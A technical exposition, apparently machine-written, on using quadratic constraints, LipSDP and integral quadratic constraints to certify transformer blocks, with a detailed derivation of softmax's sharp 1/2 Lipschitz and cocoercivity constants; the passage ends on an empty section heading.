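# Quadratic constraints for attention, softmax and normalization layers

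## Transformer layers and certificates built from quadratic constraints

A quadratic constraint is an inequality, quadratic in a function's input and output, that every input-output pair of the function satisfies. Control engineers use such inequalities to prove facts about systems they cannot solve exactly. They replace the part of the system that is hard to analyze with the inequality it satisfies, then prove the result for every component that satisfies the same inequality, which includes the original part. *Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* (2018) traces the modern theory to the work of Vladimir Yakubovich and George Zames.

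From about 2019, researchers applied the method to neural networks, mostly to bound how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. Such a bound is a certificate, meaning that it holds for every input in a stated set, including untested ones. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, are harder to certify than the networks in that early work, mainly because they multiply signals by one another. Explaining this difficulty requires the formulas of a transformer layer and the basic tools of certification.

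### One transformer block

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. The vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ then pass through a stack of blocks that all have the same form. The number $n$ of tokens that the model reads at once is the context length. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, write the block of their 1.6-billion-parameter model in two lines:

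$$h = x + \text{Attention}(\text{RMSNorm}(x)), \qquad y = h + \text{MLP}(\text{RMSNorm}(h)).$$

Each line adds a correction to its input, which is what "residual connection" means. The block is "pre-normalized" because normalization comes before both attention and the feed-forward part (MLP).

RMSNorm rescales each token's vector by its root mean square. In the form that *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives,

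$$u_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\|x_i\|^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero. Most models also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, and one can fold that factor into the next matrix. However large $x_i$ grows, the length of $u_i$ stays below $\sqrt{d}$, about 90 for a model of width 8,192.

Attention is the only place where tokens exchange information. Three learned matrices turn each normalized vector into a query, a key and a value:

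$$q_i = W_Q u_i, \qquad k_i = W_K u_i, \qquad v_i = W_V u_i.$$

The attention logits are the scaled products of queries and keys, softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} p_{ij} v_j .$$

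Here $d_h$ is the dimension of a query. The sums stop at $i$ because a text generator can use only the current and earlier positions. A model runs several such "heads" in parallel, stacks their outputs and applies a fourth matrix $W_O$. The result is the correction that the first residual connection adds. Many models also rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. This rotation is a fixed linear map for each position, and it preserves the norms of the queries and keys.

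The feed-forward part works on each token separately. With a SwiGLU gate, now a common choice, it reads, as in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026),

$$\text{MLP}(u) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\,\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}u) \odot W_{\text{up}}u\,], \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The smallest model in that paper has 24 blocks, a width of 1,024, 3,072 gated units per block and a context of 4,096 tokens, which is tiny by present standards.

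Real models depart from this template in small ways. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, notes that OLMo 2 normalizes the output of each sub-layer rather than its input, that Gemma uses a different gate function, and that Qwen3 and OLMo 2 also normalize queries and keys before multiplying them (QK normalization). QK normalization is important for certification because it bounds the logits.

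Seven of the operations in the block are multiplications by fixed matrices, which are easy to certify because they are linear. The others are the two normalizations, the query-key product, softmax, the product of attention weights and values, SiLU and the gate product. In each of the three products, both factors depend on the input.

### Lipschitz constants, sectors and slopes

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function $f$ on a set $S$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change that any two distinct points $a$ and $b$ of $S$ can produce:

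$$L = \sup_{a \ne b} \frac{\|f(b) - f(a)\|}{\|b - a\|} .$$

A Lipschitz constant on a set $S$ is global if $S$ is the whole input space and local if $S$ is a region of it. The local constant at a point is the limit of the constant as the region shrinks to that point, which for a smooth function is the norm of its derivative there. The function $x^2$ has no global constant because it gets steeper without limit, but on the interval $[-r, r]$ its constant is $2r$. Dot-product attention likewise has no global constant but has a finite one on any bounded region.

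*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a classifier has a certified Lipschitz constant $L$ and its top score leads the runner-up by $m$, no change to the input shorter than $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can alter the predicted class. A bound on $L$ that is ten times too large therefore shrinks this certified radius tenfold.

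*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) sets out simple rules for combining Lipschitz bounds. The constants multiply when functions are chained and add when they are summed, so a residual step whose correction has constant $L$ has a constant of at most $1 + L$. The resulting bounds are valid but loose. A stack of 24 blocks has 48 residual steps, and if every correction had constant 1, the rules would give a bound of $2^{48}$, about 280 trillion, for the stack. Quadratic constraints are largely an attempt to get tighter bounds by keeping more information about each part than a single number.

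The scalar function $\tanh$ shows what there is to keep. Its graph lies between the horizontal axis and the line $y = x$. That is a sector bound. In general a function with $\varphi(0) = 0$ lies in the sector $[\alpha, \beta]$ if

$$(\varphi(x) - \alpha x)(\varphi(x) - \beta x) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } x .$$

A sector bound limits only the slope of the line from the origin to each point of the graph, so the graph itself can be arbitrarily steep. For example, the function $x(1 + \sin x^2)/2$ lies in the sector $[0,1]$, but its slope is unbounded. Slope restriction is stronger because it requires every chord of the graph to have a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The derivative of $\tanh$ is $1 - \tanh^2 x$, which lies between 0 and 1, so $\tanh$ is slope-restricted on $[0, 1]$.

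Now take two inputs to $\tanh$ and write $\Delta x$ for their difference and $\Delta\varphi$ for the difference of the outputs. A slope between 0 and 1 means that $\Delta\varphi$ has the sign of $\Delta x$ and is no larger, or $\Delta\varphi\,(\Delta x - \Delta\varphi) \ge 0$. Doubled and written with a matrix, this is

$$\begin{bmatrix} \Delta x \\ \Delta\varphi \end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \Delta x \\ \Delta\varphi \end{bmatrix} \ge 0 .$$

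An inequality of this kind, on the difference of two inputs and the difference of the matching outputs, is called an incremental quadratic constraint. For slopes in $[\alpha, \beta]$, the matrix has $-2\alpha\beta$ in the top left corner, $\alpha + \beta$ off the diagonal and $-2$ in the bottom right. A Lipschitz bound has the same form, with $L^2$ and $-1$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The bound that $\tanh$ has Lipschitz constant 1 is therefore also a quadratic constraint, but it is weaker than the slope constraint because it allows a slope of $-1$.

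For functions from vectors to vectors there is a corresponding definition, which Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, state as

$$(\Delta\phi - \alpha\,\Delta x)^\top(\Delta\phi - \beta\,\Delta x) \le 0 .$$

On $[0,1]$ this reduces to $\Delta\phi^\top \Delta x \ge \|\Delta\phi\|^2$, which is called cocoercivity. The gradient of any convex function with curvature between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ satisfies the definition, and this includes $\tanh$ (the derivative of $\log\cosh x$) and softmax. Some later papers use "slope-restricted" for vector functions in a narrower sense, where each output coordinate depends only on the matching input coordinate. Softmax does not meet this narrower definition because every logit affects every weight.

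Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas's remark that all commonly used activation functions are gradients of convex functions no longer holds, because SiLU is not monotone. It dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and its slope ranges from about $-0.10$ to $1.10$. The quadratic constraint still holds with those two numbers as $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but the certificate is a little looser.

All of this has a local version. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) shows that if the input of an activation is known to stay in some interval, one needs only the smallest and largest slope on that interval. For example, the slope of $\tanh$ on $[1, 2]$ lies between 0.07 and 0.42. The interval must be established first, which Hashemi and colleagues do by passing a box of possible inputs through the network layer by layer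 and recording how wide it gets.

### From many constraints to one matrix inequality

Each of a network's many activations has its own constraint, and the S-procedure, a standard tool from control theory, combines them. To show that a quadratic expression $q_0$ is nonnegative whenever $q_1, \dots, q_m$ are, it is enough to find weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that $q_0 - \sum_i \lambda_i q_i$ is nonnegative everywhere. This is equivalent to a certain symmetric matrix having no negative eigenvalue. Because the matrix depends linearly on the weights, the condition is a linear matrix inequality. Finding the best weights is then a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can solve to global optimality. With several constraints, the original claim may be true even if no suitable weights exist.

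LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, applies this to the Lipschitz constant. Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = W_1\phi(W_0x + b_0) + b_1$, whose activation has slopes in $[0,1]$. Feed it two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$, and let $\Delta z$ be the resulting difference in the hidden units after the activation. The biases cancel. The input of unit $i$ changes by $(W_0\Delta x)_i$, so each unit obeys

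$$2\,\Delta z_i\,\big((W_0\Delta x)_i - \Delta z_i\big) \ge 0 .$$

The goal is $\|W_1\Delta z\|^2 \le \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2$, which would make $\sqrt{\rho}$ a Lipschitz bound. By the S-procedure it suffices that

$$\|W_1\Delta z\|^2 - \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 + \sum_i 2\lambda_i\,\Delta z_i\,\big((W_0\Delta x)_i - \Delta z_i\big) \le 0$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, including pairs that the network could never produce. Collecting the terms, with $T$ for the diagonal matrix of the weights $\lambda_i$, gives

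$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W_0^\top T \\ T W_0 & W_1^\top W_1 - 2T \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 ,$$

where $\preceq 0$ means that no eigenvalue is positive. The solver looks for the smallest $\rho$ for which some $T$ works. The matrix $T$ is the multiplier.

The usual alternative is to multiply the spectral norms of the weight matrices (the largest factor by which each can stretch a vector), which gives the bound $\|W_1\|\,\|W_0\|$. LipSDP's bound is never worse, because setting every $\lambda_i$ to $\|W_1\|^2$ satisfies the matrix inequality with $\rho = \|W_1\|^2\|W_0\|^2$. The product bound is therefore one of the candidates over which the solver optimizes.

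The LipSDP bound is often much tighter than the product of norms, for two reasons that small examples show. Let $W_0$ be diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1, and $W_1$ diagonal with entries 0.1 and 10. The two weights on each unit's path multiply to 1, so with $\tanh$ as the activation the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of norms is 100 because it multiplies the largest entries of the two matrices, although these act on different units. LipSDP finds 1, with weights 0.01 and 100. Forcing the two weights to be equal raises the bound to about 50, so weighting the units separately accounts for a factor of about 50 in the 100-fold improvement.

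In the second example, $f(x) = \tanh(x) - \tanh(x - b)$ for a fixed shift $b$. Both weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the product bound is 2. But the slopes of both tanh terms lie between 0 and 1, so their difference cannot exceed 1 in size, and LipSDP returns exactly 1. The product bound allows each unit to have slope $-1$, so it does not account for the cancellation.

For deeper networks, we stack the constraints of all layers into one larger inequality. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues describe three versions. LipSDP-Neuron has one weight per unit, as above. LipSDP-Layer has one weight per layer, and is faster but gives a looser bound. LipSDP-Network adds weights that couple pairs of units. They justify these weights by the fact that all units share the same activation function.

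*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) points out that the lemma behind the coupled version is incorrect and that $T$ has to be diagonal. For example, apply ReLU, the function $\max(0, x)$, to two units, and let the first unit's input move from $-1$ to $0$ and the second's from $0$ to $1$. Both inputs change by 1, so the coupled constraint would require equal output changes, but the outputs change by 0 and 1. Comparing two units is sound within one input, but comparing their changes between two inputs is not. The tightest of the published bounds therefore carry no guarantee, while the diagonal ones remain valid.

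The other weak point is computation time. In 2019, on a nine-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron needed 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. A network of 500 layers with 100 units each took about 12 minutes, but only after the researchers had split it into five-layer pieces and multiplied their bounds, which makes the overall bound somewhat looser. Solvers have improved since, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still rated methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the product of norms. For comparison, the feed-forward part of one block in the small language model described above has 3,072 gated units per token.

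### Integral quadratic constraints

So far the constraints concern single inputs, or pairs of them. A feedback loop produces signals over time, where today's output shapes tomorrow's input, and there the question is whether a disturbance dies out or grows. The standard tool is the integral quadratic constraint (IQC) of Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, which most later papers cite in its 1997 journal version. They split the loop into a linear part $G$, which may have memory, and a troublesome part $\Delta$, which may be nonlinear, varying or uncertain. The constraint relates the whole input signal $v$ of $\Delta$ to its whole output signal $w$, through their Fourier transforms $\hat v$ and $\hat w$:

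$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \begin{bmatrix} \hat v(j\omega) \\ \hat w(j\omega) \end{bmatrix}^{*} \Pi(j\omega) \begin{bmatrix} \hat v(j\omega) \\ \hat w(j\omega) \end{bmatrix} d\omega \ge 0 .$$

If the multiplier $\Pi$ is constant, the formula amounts to an ordinary quadratic constraint summed over time. $\Pi$ may also vary with the frequency $\omega$, in which case it is a dynamic multiplier and can relate the input at one moment to the output at another.

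Split $\Pi$ into four blocks, with $\Pi_{11}$ and $\Pi_{12}$ in the top row and $\Pi_{12}^*$ and $\Pi_{22}$ in the bottom row. The loop is stable, by their theorem, if

$$G^*\Pi_{11}G + G^*\Pi_{12} + \Pi_{12}^*G + \Pi_{22} \preceq -\varepsilon I \quad \text{at every frequency } \omega, \text{ for some fixed } \varepsilon > 0,$$

provided that the loop has well-defined solutions, and the constraint holds, when one scales $\Delta$ down by any factor $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The proof starts from $\tau = 0$, where there is no feedback and nothing can go wrong. The inequality gives one bound on the loop's gain that is good for every $\tau$, so one can raise $\tau$ in steps of fixed size until it reaches 1.

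An example from Megretski and Rantzer shows that dynamic multipliers can prove stability for a wider range of gains than static ones. They close a loop with gain $k$ around a third-order linear system and a saturation, a component that passes signals between $-1$ and $1$ unchanged and clips the rest. Saturation has slopes in $[0,1]$, like $\tanh$, and its static multiplier is the same 2-by-2 matrix used for $\tanh$ above. This multiplier proves stability for $k$ below 8.12. A simple dynamic multiplier due to Popov raises the limit to 8.90. The Zames–Falb multipliers, which also use the fact that saturation is monotone and symmetric about zero, prove stability for every positive $k$, so the lower limits came from the choice of multiplier and not from the loop itself.

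Computers and language models work in discrete steps, and there sums replace the integral. Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, treat a state $\xi$ that evolves as $\xi_{t+1} = A\xi_t + Bw_t$, with $w_t = \phi(C\xi_t)$. For a static constraint with matrix $M$, one looks for a positive definite matrix $P$ and a weight $\lambda \ge 0$ such that

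$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top P A - r^2 P & A^\top P B \\ B^\top P A & B^\top P B \end{bmatrix} + \lambda \begin{bmatrix} C & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} M \begin{bmatrix} C & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

If they exist for some $r < 1$, the distance to the loop's resting point at time $t$ is at most a constant times $r^t$. This uses the S-procedure again, with $\lambda$ as its weight. For dynamic multipliers, one first passes the two signals through a linear filter and then constrains the filter's output.

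A failed search for a certificate does not prove that an algorithm fails. Lessard and colleagues studied the heavy-ball method, an optimization algorithm with momentum, and found that their inequality had no solution once the ratio of the largest to the smallest slope of the gradient exceeded 18. This prompted them to look for a counterexample, and they constructed a function with ratio 25 on which the method does not find the minimum. The failed search did not settle whether the method always finds the minimum for ratios between 18 and 25.

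Researchers are still studying how to choose the multiplier. In *Learning Integral Quadratic Constraints with Applications to Observer Design*, Virdis, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) use gradient descent to optimize the multiplier while training the network. They note that certificates restricted to a plain Lipschitz bound are typically much more conservative than those with a general multiplier, especially when a system behaves differently in different directions.

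### What to ask of each component

The matrix inequality can be applied to a transformer block only if every part of the block satisfies a quadratic constraint that implies a finite gain, that is, a finite bound on output change divided by input change. If a constraint holds only on a region rather than for all inputs, the certificate is incomplete without a proof that the signals stay in that region.

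A valid constraint can still be very loose. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas list the sigmoid function as slope-restricted on $[0,1]$, which is true, but as Luo and colleagues point out, its slope never exceeds $1/4$. The bound also depends on how the function is written. MaxMin, an activation that sorts two numbers, has Lipschitz constant exactly 1, but when Pauli and colleagues rewrote it with ReLU units and applied LipSDP, they got $\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying the bounds over ten layers turns this gap alone into a factor of 32.

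## Softmax as the gradient of a convex function

Softmax is the gradient of a convex function, so it satisfies an incremental quadratic constraint for all logits. The constraint's constant does not depend on the context length.

One row of attention, of length $n$, consists of the logits $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of a single query and the weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that softmax computes from them.

### Log-sum-exp and its derivatives

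The convex function is log-sum-exp:

$$F(s) = \log \sum_{j=1}^n e^{s_j}.$$

*On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) describes the log-sum-exp function $F(s) = \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$ as an approximation of the maximum, since it exceeds the largest of the $n$ logits by at most $\log n$. For logits $(1, -1)$, $F$ equals 1.13, while the maximum is 1. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $s_i$ is $e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j} = p_i$, so the gradient of $F$ is softmax.

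For the second derivatives it helps to write $\log p_i = s_i - F(s)$. The derivative of this with respect to $s_j$ is $\delta_{ij} - p_j$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $p_i$ gives the derivative of $p_i$ itself:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j} = p_i(\delta_{ij} - p_j), \qquad \text{or} \qquad J = \operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top .$$

$J$ is the Jacobian of softmax, the matrix that turns a very small change in the logits into the resulting change in the weights. It is symmetric, as every matrix of second derivatives is. Its quadratic form in a direction $v$ is

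$$v^\top J v = \sum_i p_i v_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i v_i\Big)^2 .$$

If we draw a token at random with probabilities $p$ and take its entry of $v$, then $v^\top J v$ is the variance of that entry. Variances are never negative, so $J$ has no negative eigenvalue and $F$ is convex.

The variance also gives the upper bound, as Luo and colleagues show. Let $v$ have length 1, with smallest entry $m$ and largest entry $M$. Every entry is within $(M-m)/2$ of the midpoint of $[m, M]$, so the variance is at most $(M-m)^2/4$. Since the squares of the entries add up to 1, $(M-m)^2 \le 2(M^2 + m^2) \le 2$. The largest eigenvalue of $J$ is therefore at most $1/2$.

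In the worst case, two tokens share all the weight equally and $v$ raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount, which makes the variance exactly $1/2$. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so with three or more tokens it can only approach this case. When one token dominates, the softmax output changes much less with the logits. For weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the largest eigenvalue is 0.02. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) turns this into a bound that depends on the largest weight.

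### From the slope to a constraint

Now let the logits change by $\Delta s$, which need not be small, and let $\Delta p$ be the change in the weights. Adding up the effect of $J$ along the straight line between the two inputs gives $\Delta p = \bar J \Delta s$, where $\bar J$ is the average of $J$ on that line. An average of symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and $1/2$ is again such a matrix. Any number $\mu$ in that range satisfies $\mu^2 \le \mu/2$, hence

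$$\|\Delta p\|^2 = \Delta s^\top \bar J^2 \Delta s \le \tfrac12\, \Delta s^\top \bar J\, \Delta s = \tfrac12\, \Delta s^\top \Delta p ,$$

which rearranges to

$$\Delta p^\top \Delta s \ge 2\,\|\Delta p\|^2 .$$

So softmax is cocoercive with constant 2. More generally, by the Baillon–Haddad theorem, which Gao and Pavel use, if the gradient of a convex function has Lipschitz constant $L$, it is cocoercive with constant $1/L$. This can fail for a map that is not a gradient. For example, rotating a vector in the plane by 90 degrees and halving it also has Lipschitz constant $1/2$, but the change in output is always perpendicular to the change in input, so their inner product is zero and the map is not cocoercive.

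With a temperature $T$, softmax acts on $s/T$ and its Jacobian is $J/T$. The Lipschitz constant becomes $1/(2T)$ and the cocoercivity constant $2T$. In matrix form the constraint reads

$$\begin{bmatrix} \Delta s \\ \Delta p \end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{bmatrix} 0 & I \\ I & -4T\,I \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \Delta s \\ \Delta p \end{bmatrix} \ge 0 .$$

At $T = 1$ this is slope restriction on $[0, 1/2]$ in the vector sense. The factor $\sqrt{d_h}$ in attention is a temperature. The logits $s$ already include it, so a certificate written in terms of $s$ uses $T = 1$, while one written in terms of the raw query-key products would use $T = \sqrt{d_h}$.

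A two-token example illustrates the constraint $\Delta p^\top \Delta s \ge 2\|\Delta p\|^2$. Logits $(1, -1)$ give weights $(0.881, 0.119)$, and logits $(-1, 1)$ give the same weights in reverse. The differences are $\Delta s = (-2, 2)$ and $\Delta p = (-0.762, 0.762)$, so the left side is 3.05 and the right side is 2.32. For logits $(a, -a)$ and $(-a, a)$, the two sides are $4a\tanh a$ and $4\tanh^2 a$. For positive $a$, the constraint reduces to $\tanh a \le a$, which becomes tight as $a$ approaches 0. At $a = 0.1$, the sides are 0.0399 and 0.0397.

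Cocoercivity is stronger than the Lipschitz bound. To see by how much, suppose that a layer subtracts $c$ times the weights from the logits, giving $s - c\,p$. The Lipschitz constant of softmax yields only the bound $1 + c/2$, which is above 1 for every positive $c$. Expanding the square and applying cocoercivity gives

$$\|\Delta s - c\,\Delta p\|^2 \le \|\Delta s\|^2 - c\,(4 - c)\,\|\Delta p\|^2 ,$$

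so the layer does not amplify differences at all as long as $c \le 4$. With a cocoercivity constant of 1 in place of 2, the same calculation reaches only $c \le 2$.

For softmax, the inequality holds when summed over coordinates but not always for each coordinate separately. If two logits both start at 0 and the first rises to 2, the second weight falls from 0.5 to 0.119 although its logit has not changed. The inequality for that coordinate would then be $0 \ge 0.29$, which is false, while the sum over both coordinates gives $0.76 \ge 0.58$, which is true. A solver therefore cannot weight the tokens of a row independently, as LipSDP weights hidden units. Whether it can do better than one weight per row depends on whether richer multipliers are valid for softmax.

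### How the constant went from 1 to 1/2

Statisticians had the sharp constant long before machine learning settled on it. Böhning (1992), in *Multinomial Logistic Regression Algorithm*, wanted to fit a model whose class probabilities are a softmax without inverting a new matrix of second derivatives at every step. With six classes and ten input variables, that matrix is 50 by 50. Böhning replaced it with a fixed bound, for which one inverts a 10-by-10 matrix once. *Let's Make Block Coordinate Descent Converge Faster* (2017) restates the underlying inequality for $k$ classes as

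$$\operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top \preceq \tfrac12\Big(I - \tfrac1k \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. The matrix on the right has no eigenvalue above $1/2$, so the Lipschitz bound follows immediately.

Later work in control and machine learning mostly used 1 as the Lipschitz constant of softmax. Gao and Pavel dropped the subtracted squared mean from the variance formula and bounded the remaining term, $\sum_i p_i v_i^2$, by $\|v\|^2$. This gave them a Lipschitz constant and a cocoercivity constant of 1 at $T = 1$. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas likewise list softmax as slope-restricted on $[0,1]$. Both results are correct but not tight. For softmax at inverse temperature $\beta$, the appendix of *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) gives the sharp Lipschitz constant $\beta/2$ and the sharp cocoercivity constant $2/\beta$. These apparently had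 little effect on the constants others used.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) lists nine papers from 2017 to 2024 that take the constant to be 1, and one, by Xu and colleagues in 2022, that gives $1/4$. The value $1/4$ is the more serious error, because using a constant that is too small can lead to a false certificate. In the two-token example above, the weights change by 0.38 times as much as the logits, so the constant must be larger than $1/4$. The bound $1/4$ does hold for the derivative of a single weight with respect to its own logit, which is $p_i(1 - p_i)$.

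Nair's main result, which Nair published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, is that $1/2$ holds in every $p$-norm and not only the Euclidean one. (Since $p$ already denotes the weights, call the exponent $r$. The norm is the sum of the absolute entries for $r = 1$, the usual length for $r = 2$, and the largest absolute entry for $r = \infty$.) The proof adds up the absolute entries in row $i$ of the Jacobian:

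$$p_i(1 - p_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} p_i p_j = 2p_i(1 - p_i) \le \tfrac12 .$$

The largest row sum is the Lipschitz constant at that point for $r = \infty$. Because $J$ is symmetric, it is also the constant for $r = 1$. A standard interpolation inequality then bounds the constant for every $r$ in between. The bound for $r = \infty$ means that if no logit changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no weight changes by more than $\varepsilon/2$.

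Whether softmax ever reaches $1/2$ depends on the norm:

| Norm | Two tokens | Three or more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $r = 1$ or $r = \infty$ | reached at equal logits | reached whenever one token has weight exactly $1/2$, as with logits $(\log(n-1), 0, \dots, 0)$ |
| $1 < r < \infty$, including the Euclidean norm | reached at equal logits | only approached, as two tokens come to share all the weight equally |

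The difference does not matter for a certificate, because a bound for all inputs has to cover values that softmax comes arbitrarily close to. In one of Nair's examples, two of ten logits are 0 and the other eight are $-20$, and the ratio is already 0.49999995.

Nair also measured how close trained models come to the bound. The experiment added small random perturbations to the attention logits that a model computes on real data, and recorded the largest ratio of output change to logit change over all layers, heads and tokens. On 100 prompts from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics, the largest ratio was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. For three sizes of Vision Transformer (ViT), an image model, the ratio stayed below 0.5 on 100 images from each of two datasets. In a small control task with two actions and $T = 1/4$, where the bound is 2, the measured value was 1.9996.

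The proof guarantees that no measurement can exceed the bound, but attention rows in trained language models do come this close to it in practice. One therefore cannot assume a smaller constant for these rows without further information, such as a bound on the logits. Each measurement is a maximum over a very large number of rows, so it is weak evidence about typical ones. Random perturbations of a long row seldom point in the worst direction, so the values near 0.5 probably come from short rows.

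The factor of two can determine whether a proof works. Nair considers two players of a zero-sum game with payoff matrix $A$ who repeatedly respond to each other's strategy by softmax at temperature $\tau$. Each response has Lipschitz constant at most $\|A\|/(2\tau)$, so play converges to a unique equilibrium if $\tau > \|A\|/2$. With the old constant, the same argument requires $\tau > \|A\|$. Nair states the result for every norm, but the proof assumes that $A$ and its transpose have the same norm, which in general is true only for the Euclidean norm.

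### Equal logits and common shifts

Softmax is not zero at zero, which affects how a certificate can use the constraint. Equal logits give every token the weight $1/n$, so the sector version of the constraint, $s^\top p \ge 2\|p\|^2$, fails at $s = 0$, where it would require $0 \ge 2/n$.

Subtracting the uniform vector from softmax gives a map that is zero at zero. Combettes and Pesquet (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities*, show that this map is a proximity operator, meaning that it maps each $x$ to the minimizer $y$ of $\varphi(y) + \|x - y\|^2/2$ for some convex function $\varphi$. Every proximity operator is cocoercive with constant 1, so this one, being zero at zero, lies in the sector $[0,1]$. The sharp cocoercivity constant narrows the sector to $[0, 1/2]$.

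A sector-based stability proof needs the shift, usually around the loop's equilibrium instead of zero. A Lipschitz certificate does not, because the uniform vector cancels when we take differences. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas point out that shifting a slope-restricted function needs no further assumption, since $\phi(x + x^*) - \phi(x^*)$ lies in the corresponding sector for any $x^*$. The subtracted part must still be added back elsewhere in the model. For attention, the output becomes the plain average of the values plus a sum of the values with weights $p_j - 1/n$. In a text generator, the row length $n$ grows with every token, so this split changes at each step.

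The other property is that softmax does not change when the same constant $c$ is added to every logit, because this multiplies every exponential by $e^c$ and the factor cancels. Abdelraouf and Shamma (2026), in *Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?*, note that the Jacobian maps only the multiples of $\mathbf{1}$ to zero. The lower slope in the constraint is therefore exactly 0, and bounding the logits cannot raise it.

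In a feedback loop, this means that softmax cannot correct a drift common to all logits. Abdelraouf and Shamma study learning rules that consist of a linear system followed by softmax. In the simplest one, each action's score is the running total of its payoffs. If every action pays 1 per unit of time, the scores grow without bound while the probabilities stay constant. A certificate that requires bounded scores must fail here, even though the behavior is fine. One has to certify the differences between scores or show that the linear part is stable along $\mathbf{1}$.

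Gao and Pavel's convergence proof has to deal with both properties. In their loop the scores $z$ follow $\dot z = u - z$, where $u$ is the vector of payoffs under the current probabilities $p$. They assume that a change in the probabilities never has a positive product with the resulting change in payoffs, which is true of rock-paper-scissors. As a measure of distance from the resting point $z^*$, with probabilities $p^*$, they use the gap between log-sum-exp and its tangent at $z^*$:

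$$V(z) = F(z) - F(z^*) - p^{*\top}(z - z^*) .$$

Centering $V$ at $z^*$ takes care of the shift. Its rate of change is

$$\dot V = -(p - p^*)^\top (z - z^*) + (p - p^*)^\top (u - u^*) .$$

The payoff assumption makes the last term at most zero, and cocoercivity bounds the first, so $\dot V \le -2\|p - p^*\|^2$ when $T = 1$ and the sharp constant is used. But $V$ is also zero at $z^* + c\mathbf{1}$ for every $c$, so its convergence to zero would not rule out a drift common to all the scores. Gao and Pavel use the $-z$ in the linear part in an extra step to show that the scores themselves converge. In rock-paper-scissors, the probabilities converge to one third each.

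The same insensitivity can make a certificate tighter. The weights always sum to 1, so the entries of $\Delta p$ sum to 0, but the matrix constraint above does not enforce this. It allows the pair $\Delta s = c\mathbf{1}$ and $\Delta p = (c/2)\mathbf{1}$, which softmax cannot produce. Replacing $I$ in the two off-diagonal blocks by $\Pi = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/n$, which subtracts the mean, removes such pairs. The resulting constraint is the incremental form of Böhning's inequality, and it yields $\|\Delta p\| \le \tfrac12\|\Pi\,\Delta s\|$.

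Subtracting the mean key can tighten the bound a lot when the keys have much in common. For example, if two keys are fixed at $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ and only the query changes, the matrix of keys has spectral norm 14.1, but nearly all of it comes from the shared first coordinate, which moves both logits equally. Subtracting the mean key reduces the norm to 1.41, which makes the bound on the change in the attention weights ten times smaller.

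## Multipliers for functions that mix their coordinates

Much of LipSDP's accuracy comes from having a free weight for each hidden unit. The weights can differ because each unit's output depends only on its own input. Two recent control papers, *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) and *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026), rely on the same freedom when they build their multipliers from an arbitrary positive diagonal matrix. Both study contraction, the property that any two trajectories of a system approach each other. Their multipliers are not valid for softmax, because each softmax output depends on every input.

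### One weight per softmax row

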